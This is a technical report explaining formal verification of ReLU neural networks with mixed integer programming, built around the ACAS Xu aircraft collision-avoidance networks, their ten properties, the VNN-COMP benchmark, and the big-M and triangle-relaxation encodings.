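# Formal verification of neural networks with mixed integer programming, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark

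## Networks, properties and what counts as a proof

Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove, by computation, that the network behaves acceptably on every input in some region, including untested ones. The idea comes from software verification, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. Such a proof needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, and nobody can write one for a task like recognising a cat. Researchers therefore try to prove narrower statements about particular inputs and particular features of the output.

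Since 2017 the field has repeatedly used the ACAS Xu networks, a set of small prototypes that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn away from an intruder. A few of the examples here come from them.

### The network and the question

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Write x for the vector of inputs and set a₀ = x. Each hidden layer i has a matrix of weights Wᵢ and a vector of biases bᵢ, which training has settled before verification starts. The layer computes

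zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, and then aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ).

In the first step, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. The second step applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each neuron separately, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last layer usually does only the first step, so the output y = f(x) is a list of scores. Most classifiers select the option with the highest score, but the aircraft networks select the one with the lowest.

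A ReLU is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it returns zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear function of its input. The complete function therefore consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges, and the exact methods in this report all exploit this structure.

An input-output property has the form "if x lies in X, then f(x) lies in Y". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses this form throughout its survey of methods. The input region X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input, but any region bounded by linear inequalities works. The output condition Y is a set of linear inequalities on the scores, for example that the first score exceeds the second.

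Verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The number of cases they must rule out depends on the property. In a network with five scores, the property "option A never has the lowest score" fails when A's score is at or below the other four, which is a single set of inequalities that must all hold together. The property "option A always has the lowest score" fails if any of the four rivals scores lower, so the verifier has to rule out four alternatives. At VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, the input files describe the counterexample, not the property itself. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that each file lists alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a set of conditions joined by "and".

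The same question can be written as an optimization problem, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) do for classifiers in *SoK*. For the correct class c and each rival class j, an optimization solver finds the smallest value of y_c − y_j anywhere in the region. If that minimum is positive for every rival, no input in the region can change the classification, and the property is proved. If it is negative for some rival, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

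### Why testing cannot settle it

Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1, three ReLUs, and the output

y = 10,000·max(0, x − 0.5002) − 20,000·max(0, x − 0.5005) + 10,000·max(0, x − 0.5008).

The property to check is that y never exceeds 1. Testing the network at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 takes 1,001 tests, and the output is exactly 0 in all of them. But at x = 0.5005 the output is 3. The three terms cancel everywhere except on an interval 0.0006 wide that lies between two test points. A finer grid would catch this spike but could still miss a narrower one. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of inputs. The same spacing over five inputs takes about 10¹⁵ tests, which is too many to be practical.

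Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced both the Reluplex verifier and the aircraft benchmark in *Reluplex*. As an example from real certification practice, they note that engineers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They judge this insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

An adversarial attack is a better test than a grid of inputs. It starts from some input and follows the network's gradient towards a violation, and it often finds one within seconds. But a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *SoundnessBench*, a set of networks they trained to misclassify certain chosen points while correctly classifying the perturbed inputs that attacks produced during training. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could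 find, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. Each of these makes a robustness property false, but the standard attacks do not find them.

### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier searches for a counterexample to the property. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. SAT (satisfiable) means that the verifier has found one, so the property is false. Newcomers often confuse the two because "satisfiable" sounds like good news. A timeout means that the verifier reached its time limit without an answer, which is not evidence that the property is true or false.

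A SAT answer is much easier to check than an UNSAT answer because it comes with a concrete input that anyone can run through the network. UNSAT is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and most tools supply nothing that an outsider could quickly confirm. So when two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the one that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and it loses 150 for a wrong answer.

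A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete, or exact, if it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that a complete algorithm recognise every true property. Albarghouthi also applies both words to the formula that represents a network, which is sound if it includes all of the network's behaviour and complete if it adds no other behaviour. In this report, both words describe verifiers unless otherwise stated.

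An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", and a tiny network shows how that comes about. Katz and colleagues use one with a single input and two ReLUs as their running example, and its equations give

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

They describe the output as always equal to the input. This is true for the inputs from 0 to 1 that they then examine, but for negative inputs the equations return −x. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the property that y stays at or below 1.5 holds, because y is the absolute value of x and cannot exceed 1.

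Suppose a verifier bounds each ReLU separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to establish the property, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound ignores the link between the two neurons, which can never both be large at once. A complete verifier recovers this link by splitting into cases. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU returns zero and y = x; if x is at most 0, the first returns zero and y = −x. Either way y is at most 1, which proves the property. Exact verification takes a lot of computation because a network of useful size has so many of these cases.

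Li and colleagues distinguish complete from incomplete methods by what the answer "not verified" means. A complete method gives this answer only when a counterexample exists, whereas an incomplete one may give it because its bounds were too loose. In practice the difference can be small. *E-Globe* (2026) classes its method as incomplete but reports that it settles nearly all instances. When the method can't settle an instance, it still returns an interval, no wider than a chosen tolerance, that contains the smallest margin. A complete verifier that reaches its time limit gives the user no more information than an answer of "unknown" would.

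A verification method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs. Zhou and colleagues report that in the 2023 competition the verifier Marabou marked every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark as proved, and no other participant could refute any of these results. They later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in how Marabou used an external solver. Using planted counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues then found bugs in Marabou and two other leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Rounding errors can also undermine soundness, even in correctly written programs.

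### Local robustness and properties with a meaning

The most studied property is local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. These inputs form a small box centred on x. Local robustness is popular largely because researchers can state it for any classifier and any data point without knowing anything about the application.

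Local robustness is a modest guarantee. It covers only the neighbourhood of one point x, and a network that gives the wrong advice at x still counts as robust if it gives the same wrong advice throughout that neighbourhood. Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, rule this out by requiring the correct label, which means somebody must know what that label is.

Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points on one of the aircraft networks, each with five values of δ. At one point they found counterexamples for δ = 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved robustness for 0.025 and 0.01, so the largest safe δ there lies somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. Another point was robust at all five sizes, and the time for each proof shows what a larger region can cost:

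| δ | Time to prove robustness (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

The box grew tenfold in each direction and the proof took more than two thousand times as long.

Other properties start from the application. One that Katz and colleagues wrote for the aircraft networks concerns an intruder close ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The box covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, bearings within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, an intruder heading nearly opposite to the aircraft's, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The advisory "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, must not have the lowest score anywhere in the box. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so a proof means that it never recommends "clear of conflict" in this situation.

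A pilot or a regulator can understand such a statement, and can dispute it. The limits of the box come from someone's judgement about which encounters are dangerous, and the box is not centred on a data point. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification. He notes that writing good properties takes an expert in collision avoidance, and that even the expert may miss corner cases. A verifier can prove a property that leaves out an important encounter.

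### The solvers underneath

**Linear programs.** A linear program is a set of linear inequalities over real-valued variables, with a linear quantity to minimise or maximise. A solver returns the best point that satisfies every inequality, or reports that no such point exists. Some algorithms guarantee polynomial running time, but Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, notes that the older simplex method is often faster in practice despite its exponential worst case. Once every ReLU in a network is fixed as on or off, the constraints are all linear. For a ReLU with input z and output a, "on" means a = z and z ≥ 0, and "off" means a = 0 and z ≤ 0. Solving one linear program then shows whether a counterexample exists with that pattern of on and off ReLUs. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), which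 is too many to check one by one.

A mixed integer program (MIP, or MILP) is a linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is off or on, so a single MIP can represent every on/off pattern of the network's ReLUs. The solver begins with the LP relaxation, an easier linear program that lets those variables take fractional values. For example, to maximise a whole number p subject to 2p ≤ 3, the solver first finds the relaxation's solution, p = 1.5. This is not a whole number, but it proves that no answer can exceed 1.5. The solver then splits the problem into p ≤ 1 and p ≥ 2. The second case has no solution and the first gives p = 1, which is the answer. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits the problem into cases, bounds each one with a relaxation, and drops every case whose bound shows that it needs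 no further search. In verification, the solver looks for the smallest margin. If a relaxation shows that the margin stays positive throughout a case, the solver can discard that case and all the on/off patterns inside it. Tighter bounds let it discard more patterns at a time.

**Satisfiability solvers.** A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, searches for values that make a formula over true/false variables true. The formula is normally a list of clauses, and at least one part of each clause must be true. In "(p or q) and (not p or r)", setting p to true forces r to be true, and the solver makes such deductions automatically. When it reaches a contradiction it backtracks, and modern solvers also add a clause that excludes the cause. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines this search with a procedure for statements about numbers, such as linear inequalities. A ReLU can then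 be written as "if z > 0 then a = z, and if z ≤ 0 then a = 0". Albarghouthi points out that, for linear arithmetic over the reals, the SMT problem is equivalent to mixed integer programming, and the choice between the two depends partly on speed. SMT solvers can also reason about bitvectors, the fixed-width binary numbers that a computer stores. That would let a verifier treat a network exactly as the hardware runs it, but he warns that such problems are usually harder to solve than their counterparts over the reals.

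## The ACAS Xu networks and their ten properties

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and advises a manoeuvre when one comes too close. Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry one called TCAS (the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which engineers developed in response to midair collisions between airliners. Its successor, ACAS X, is a family of systems with a common design. According to the GlobalSpec catalogue of technical standards, the Xa and Xo variants are for aircraft that use TCAS today, while ACAS Xu is for platforms with a wider range of sensors and performance, such as unmanned aircraft.

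### A table of scores

The engineers behind ACAS X built a probabilistic model of encounters and had a computer work out the best advisory in every situation, instead of writing a rule by hand for each kind of encounter. The model is a Markov decision process, which has four parts: the states (where the aircraft are and how they are moving), the actions (the possible advisories), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a penalty for each undesirable event. The penalty is large for a collision and small for an alert.

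The score Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of giving advisory a in state s and then the best advisories from that point on:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the minimum is over the next advisory a′. Dynamic programming solves this equation backwards in time, first scoring the last moment of an encounter, then using those scores to compute the ones a moment earlier, and so on.

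As an example with invented numbers, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert. If flying straight on carries a 0.2% risk of collision and turning cuts it to 0.02%, "clear of conflict" has an expected penalty of 20 and the turn has an expected penalty of 10 + 2 = 12, so the system should advise the turn. If the risk of flying straight on is only 0.05%, "clear of conflict" has an expected penalty of 5, which is lower than that of any turn because the alert alone adds 10.

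The process is also "partially observable", since sensors never give the exact state. ACAS Xu handles this by taking several possible states, each with a weight, and averaging every advisory's score over them. The sizes of the scores therefore matter, as well as their order. (Some of the papers reverse the sign and treat the highest score as the best.)

A state in the ACAS Xu table has seven variables. Five describe the encounter as seen from above, one is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and one is the previous advisory, which allows the system to penalise changing the advisory. The grid has 120 million states. With five advisories for each, the table holds 600 million scores, or about 2.4 GB at four bytes each. This is a reduced version of the table produced by dynamic programming, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The engineers shrank it by a factor of 180 by dropping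 grid points where the scores vary smoothly.

Two gigabytes was too much for certified avionics, though a modern computer can handle it easily. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the logic had to run on hardware that was already approved. They know of no formal size limit for such hardware, but estimate that anything below 120 MB would be acceptable.

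### Compressing the table

Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried two ways to shrink the table. The first, which they called origami compression, merges parts of the table that are nearly identical or mirror images. It reduced the table to between 813 and 173 MB, depending on how much error they allowed. The 813 MB version changed the best advisory in 0.34% of states. The 173 MB version, which was still above 120 MB, changed it in 11.61%.

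Their second method was to train a neural network to reproduce the table. It had seven inputs, one for each state variable, and six hidden layers of ReLUs. Its 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size.

Training the network on ordinary squared error worked badly because in many states the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a small error can swap them and change the aircraft's behaviour. Julian, Lopez and their co-authors therefore used an asymmetric penalty, which is larger for errors that make the best advisory look worse or the others look better. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network kept from 72–74% to 90–94%.

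Over the whole grid, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07% of states, or about 2.5 million. The full ranking of advisories differed in 37.94% of states, because training did little to preserve the order below the best advisory.

The network nevertheless did slightly better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters:

| Probability per encounter | Table | Network |
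|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 0.01546% | 0.01272% |
| Any alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Reversal of a turn advisory | 0.74% | 0.69% |

Julian and colleagues think the reason is interpolation. Real encounters fall between grid points, where the table uses the nearest point's values and the network's output varies smoothly. In one simulated encounter, this made the network alert earlier, and the aircraft avoided a collision that occurred with the table. They caution that the simulations concentrate on near misses, and that the drop in alerts might disappear in a broader sample of traffic.

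Speed was the remaining problem. One evaluation of the network took about 100 times as long as a table lookup on the test machine, or 50 times as long in a later measurement by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen. With up to 30 intruders and several possible states for each, the system may need hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories. Removing connections did not help enough, because removing 60% of them doubled the error. The solution was to split the training data into 45 parts and train a small network on each. Only one of these networks has to run for any given state, and this approach was 3% faster than the table.

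In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks produced by the split had a near-collision probability 25% above that of an updated table. One cause was a penalty that jumps abruptly at the edge of a region, which a continuous function like a ReLU network cannot reproduce. The researchers removed this penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output instead. They also trained the networks to allow for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final set had a near-collision probability slightly below the table's (0.01451% against 0.01472%) but more reversals (3.1% against 2.7%). The benchmark networks are closely related but have 50 neurons in each hidden layer instead of 45, so these figures may not apply to them exactly.

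### The 45 networks

Katz and colleagues published the benchmark version in 2017. Five of the seven state variables are inputs to every network, and the other two determine which network to use.

| Variable | Unit | Role |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, distance to the intruder | feet | input |
| θ, direction to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's heading | radians | input |
| ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's | radians | input |
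| v_own, speed of the aircraft | feet per second | input |
| v_int, speed of the intruder | feet per second | input |
| τ, time until loss of vertical separation | seconds | selects the network: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 |
| a_prev, previous advisory | none | selects the network: one of the five advisories |

Nine values of τ and five previous advisories make 45 combinations. The network N₂,₃, for example, covers the case where the previous advisory was weak left (the second of the five) and τ is 5 seconds (the third of the nine values). Angles are measured anticlockwise and range from −π to π, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left.

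Each network is fully connected, with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, for a total of 300 ReLUs and 13,305 weights and biases. The 45 networks together have about 599,000 parameters, nearly the same number as the single large network they replaced. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. All the advisories are horizontal, and altitude affects the scores only through τ.

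Each network fixes the values of τ and the previous advisory, so a verifier does not have to treat either as a variable. It checks a requirement on one network if the requirement covers a single combination of those values, and on each of the 45 networks separately if it covers all of them.

### What the standard uses

The networks are a research prototype, and the published standard for ACAS Xu uses lookup tables instead. RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, published *DO-386 Vol I Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2020) in December of that year, together with a second volume that describes the algorithms. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the equivalent ED-275, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), in the same month. The algorithm volume of ED-275 describes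 one module that detects and tracks other aircraft and another that resolves threats. The second module has a vertical part, for climbs and descents, and a horizontal part, for turns. The volume refers readers elsewhere for "the process of optimizing the lookup tables", so the design it specifies gets its scores from tables.

The 45 networks approximate only the scores used to choose horizontal advisories. They do not handle tracking, vertical advisories, or the averaging over possible states. A proof about a network therefore covers only one component of a design that the standard did not adopt.

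DO-386 is a performance standard that specifies what equipment must do, so it cannot establish what operators have installed today. The research papers give no sign of networks in service either. In 2018, Julian and colleagues called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) still described networks as a suggested way to compress the tables.

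### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues had three aims in choosing what to prove. The networks should not advise unnecessary turns, they should not give inconsistent advice within a region where one advisory is clearly right, and they should not advise strong turns when τ is high. The ten properties that follow from these aims apply to different networks:

| Property | Requirement | Networks checked in 2017 |
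|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, the COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| 2 | In the same situation, COC does not have the highest score, so it is never the worst advisory | 36: every network whose previous advisory is not COC |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, COC does not have the lowest score | 42: all except those with previous advisory COC and τ of 60, 80 or 100 |
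| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and flying away more slowly than the aircraft, COC does not have the lowest score | the same 42 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, strong right has the lowest score | previous advisory COC, τ = 0 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, COC has the lowest score | previous advisory COC, τ = 0 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, neither strong turn has the lowest score | previous advisory COC, τ = 100 |
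| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, either COC or weak left has the lowest score | previous advisory weak left, τ = 100 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, strong left has the lowest score even though the previous advisory was weak right | previous advisory weak right, τ = 5 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, COC has the lowest score | previous advisory strong left, τ = 20 |

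Property 1 is a threshold on a single score. Written in full, its input region is

- ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet
- v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second
- v_int ≤ 60 feet per second

with no restriction on either angle. The required output is a COC score of at most 1,500. A counterexample is any input in the region with a COC score above 1,500, so the verifier has just one output inequality to consider.

Property 1 covers an unusual situation, in which the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away and moving at about 40 miles per hour while the aircraft is flying faster than the speed of sound at sea level. Property 7 allows any angles, distances up to 60,760 feet, aircraft speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. If those limits mark the networks' full input range, property 1 covers about one five-thousandth of it. Property 1 also doesn't require COC to be the recommended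 advisory. A network could satisfy it with a COC score of 1,400 and still recommend a turn with a score of 1,300, because the advisory with the lowest score is the one recommended.

Property 4 concerns the order of the scores. Its input region is

- 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet
- −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees to either side of straight ahead
- ψ = 0, so both aircraft have the same heading
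- v_own ≥ 1,000 feet per second
- 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 feet per second

Property 4 requires that COC not have the lowest of the five scores. The aircraft is overtaking the intruder by at least 200 feet per second and would reach it within nine seconds. If the two are at the same altitude, the system should clearly advise a turn. But the property fixes ψ at a single value, so a proof of it does not cover an intruder whose heading differs by even a hundredth of a radian.

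Katz and colleagues left three networks out of properties 3 and 4, probably because "clear of conflict" may be a sensible answer in the cases those networks cover. In these cases, no turn is in force and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute.

Property 3 is the head-on encounter described earlier. It covers the same distances as property 4, but the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second changes the heading by under 3 degrees in that time. The property is a reasonable check that the network advises a turn when one is obviously needed, but no advisory issued that late could do much to prevent a collision.

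The number of alternatives that a verifier must rule out also varies by property. Properties 2, 3 and 4 have one each, while properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 have four each because they require a specific advisory. Property 7 has two, one for each strong turn. Property 8 has three, because it fails if weak right, strong left or strong right scores below both of the permitted advisories. The input region of property 6 also has two parts, since θ must be at least 0.7 radians to the left or to the right.

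A formal requirement can also turn out to be stricter than intended. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks, and Katz and colleagues then decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The earlier compression work suggests that training may also have contributed, because training to preserve the best advisory does little to preserve which advisory ranks worst.

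### How the set became a standard test

Anyone can download the weights, so other groups could run their own verifiers on exactly the same problems. Jia and Rinard (2021) report in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that the networks' creators could not release the training data or the source code for regulatory reasons, and that they suggested generating a substitute table with the open-source program HorizontalCAS. An outsider who finds a counterexample therefore cannot check what the original table advises for that input. Katz and colleagues had access to the table and checked it for a counterexample to property 8.

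Their size also made the networks a useful benchmark in 2017, because existing tools could handle some of the queries but left room for improvement. Earlier tools built for neural networks had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, while an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. General-purpose solvers also struggled. In a comparison on two of the networks, the commercial solver Gurobi finished three of eight simple queries within a four-hour limit. The new Reluplex verifier finished all eight but ran out of time on some of the ten properties.

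Having only five inputs also helped, because a verifier can cut a five-dimensional box into smaller boxes and treat each one separately. This is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels, so the benchmark is unrepresentative, and a method that does well by splitting the inputs may be of no use on an image classifier. The largest image network in the benchmark list of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

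The properties have physical meaning, which gave the networks an appeal that random test problems lack. But Jia and Rinard call the properties only a "sanity check" on the networks, which fairly describes how much the properties cover.

The set is still in use, long after it stopped being a challenge for the tools. *MUC-G4* (2025), which proposes a way to re-verify a network after compression, uses the 45 networks as a test case. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* is a worked example for users of its commercial software. All seven tools in the final ranking of VNN-COMP 2025 attempted the benchmark.

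The competition's set of problems differs slightly from the 2017 paper's. Kaulen and colleagues check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, as the original authors did in later work, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. This gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances, where an instance is one property on one network with a time limit. In 2025 the limit was 116 seconds, which kept the total within six hours.

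The networks that Katz and colleagues chose give 171 instances. The competition adds 15 more by checking property 2 on the nine networks whose previous advisory is COC, and properties 3 and 4 on the three networks left out in 2017. A counterexample on those three networks earns a verifier full points but does not necessarily show a fault in the network, because nobody had claimed that either property should hold there.

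## Writing a network as a mixed integer program

Most of a neural network is already linear. Its weighted sums are linear equations, and the input box and output conditions are linear inequalities. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that convolutional layers, average pooling and several other common parts of image networks are linear too. The ReLUs are not, so writing a network as a mixed integer program requires expressing h = max(0, z) using only linear inequalities and a variable that is either 0 or 1.

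This encoding only works for a network whose weights are fixed. As Fischetti and Jo (2017) point out in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, the weights are also variables during training, so the weighted sums multiply one variable by another and are no longer linear.

### Four inequalities for each ReLU

Let z be the input to a ReLU and h its output. Suppose that z stays between l and u, the neuron's pre-activation bounds, for every network input in the region. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is on throughout the region and h = z. If u is at most 0, it is off throughout and h = 0. If l is below 0 and u is above 0, the neuron is called unstable and may be on or off within the region. Only unstable neurons need a binary variable a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off.

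Two inequalities hold in both states:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z

They stop h from being too small. To stop it from being too large, the program also needs h ≤ z when the neuron is on and h ≤ 0 when it is off. Each of these can be false in the other state, so the encoding adds a term that loosens it there:

- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, which requires z ≥ 0 because h ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes h ≤ u, which excludes nothing because z never exceeds u.

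Setting a = 0 turns the third inequality into h ≤ 0, so h = 0. Because h ≥ z, this is possible only when z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes h ≤ z − l, which h = 0 satisfies because z is never below l. When z = 0, either value of a gives h = 0. The four inequalities therefore hold for some value of a exactly when h = max(0, z).

Textbooks call this the big-M method, after the large constant M that usually loosens the inequalities. Here u and −l serve that purpose. Larger constants would describe the same function, as long as a has to be a whole number. If incorrect bounds make the constants too small, the inequalities would exclude some of the network's real behaviour, and the solver could report that no counterexample exists when one does.

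An ACAS Xu network needs at most 300 binary variables and 1,200 of these inequalities, plus 305 equations for the weighted sums. This is a small program for a commercial solver, but the number of on/off combinations makes it hard to solve.

### The triangle relaxation

The LP relaxation lets a take any value from 0 to 1. For a given z, the limit u·a rises as a grows and the limit z − l(1 − a) falls, so h can be largest where the two meet. Setting them equal gives

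a = (z − l) / (u − l), and so h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The right-hand side is a straight line from h = 0 at z = l to h = u at z = u. With h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function follows the two lower sides. All of the relaxation's error comes from allowing every other point in the triangle as well.

Tjeng and colleagues prove that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing the function between l and u. They add that Ehlers's earlier linear description of a ReLU, which has no binary variable, gives the same triangle. No linear inequalities in z and h alone can tighten this region, but z is a weighted sum of other variables with their own limits, and inequalities that use those variables can tighten it.

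The triangle's area is −l·u/2, so looser bounds make the relaxation looser. If z ranges from −1 to 1 and the program uses those bounds, the relaxation allows h to reach 0.5 when z = 0. If the program uses −100 and 100 instead, h can reach 50 at the same point.

### Encoding the output conditions

The number of programs needed to check a property depends on whether a counterexample must meet all of several conditions or at least one of them. The scores for clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right are y_COC, y_WL, y_WR, y_SL and y_SR.

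Property 4 of the aircraft networks requires that COC not have the lowest score when the aircraft is overtaking an intruder straight ahead. A counterexample must satisfy four inequalities at once:

y_COC ≤ y_WL, y_COC ≤ y_WR, y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR.

The verifier needs only one program, which combines these inequalities with those for the network and the input box. The input in any feasible solution is a counterexample, and if there is no feasible solution, the property holds. To find the margin, the verifier can instead minimise a new variable t subject to t ≥ y_COC − y_j for each of the four rivals j. The minimum is the smallest amount by which COC's score exceeds the lowest rival score anywhere in the input box, so a positive minimum proves the property.

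Property 5 requires strong right to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Now a single rival is enough to break it:

y_COC ≤ y_SR, or y_WL ≤ y_SR, or y_WR ≤ y_SR, or y_SL ≤ y_SR.

(Solvers accept "≤" but not "<", so a tie counts as a violation here, which errs on the safe side.) A linear program cannot contain an "or". The simplest remedy is to solve four programs, one for each rival, and to accept the property only if all four are infeasible. The other remedy is to put the choice inside one program with more binary variables, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) do in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*. Each rival j gets a binary variable c_j, and the constraints are

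- y_j ≤ y_SR + M(1 − c_j) for each j
- c_COC + c_WL + c_WR + c_SL ≥ 1

where M is at least as large as any possible value of y_j − y_SR. When c_j = 1, rival j has to beat or tie with strong right. When c_j = 0, its inequality excludes nothing.

The single program has a weak relaxation. The solver can set all four c_j to 1/4, which satisfies the sum and leaves a slack of 0.75M in every inequality. The relaxation therefore provides little information until the solver branches on the c_j, and then it is solving the four separate programs anyway. Tjeng and colleagues handle the "or" in a third way, by encoding the best rival score exactly, again with one binary variable per rival. They first drop any rival whose bounds show it can never be the best.

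A threshold on one score can be checked by solving an optimization problem. Property 1 requires the COC score to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow, so the solver maximizes y_COC over the box and the verifier compares the maximum with 1,500.

An input region in several parts multiplies the number of programs. Property 6, with four rivals and a region in two parts, takes eight.

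Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. A linear program cannot represent this layer exactly, but Cheng and colleagues show that the verifier can often leave it out. The probability of class i is at least α times that of class j exactly when the score of i, before the softmax, exceeds the score of j by at least ln α. A condition on the ratio of two probabilities can therefore be written as a linear condition on the two scores.

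### A two-neuron example

Take the network

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1,

and the property y ≤ 0.6. A person can see that y is 0 for negative x, then equals x up to x = 0.5, and stays at 0.5 after that. The property is true, with 0.1 to spare.

Of the ways to look for a proof, interval arithmetic takes the least computation. The first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1 and the second a value between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 1 − 0 = 1, but this bound is too loose to complete the proof.

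For the mixed integer program, the first neuron has z₁ = x with bounds −1 and 1, and the second has z₂ = x − 0.5 with bounds −1.5 and 0.5. The program is to maximise h₁ − h₂ subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and

| First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|
| h₁ ≥ 0 | h₂ ≥ 0 |
| h₁ ≥ x | h₂ ≥ x − 0.5 |
| h₁ ≤ a₁ | h₂ ≤ 0.5a₂ |
| h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁ | h₂ ≤ x + 1 − 1.5a₂ |

with a₁ and a₂ equal to 0 or 1.

In the relaxation, the solver makes h₁ as large and h₂ as small as the triangles allow. The top of the first triangle is h₁ = (x + 1)/2, and the bottom of the second is the larger of 0 and x − 0.5. The difference h₁ − h₂ rises as (x + 1)/2 until x = 0.5, then falls as 1 − x/2. Its maximum is therefore 0.75, at x = 0.5, with h₁ = 0.75, h₂ = 0 and a₁ = 0.75. This is better than the interval bound but still above 0.6.

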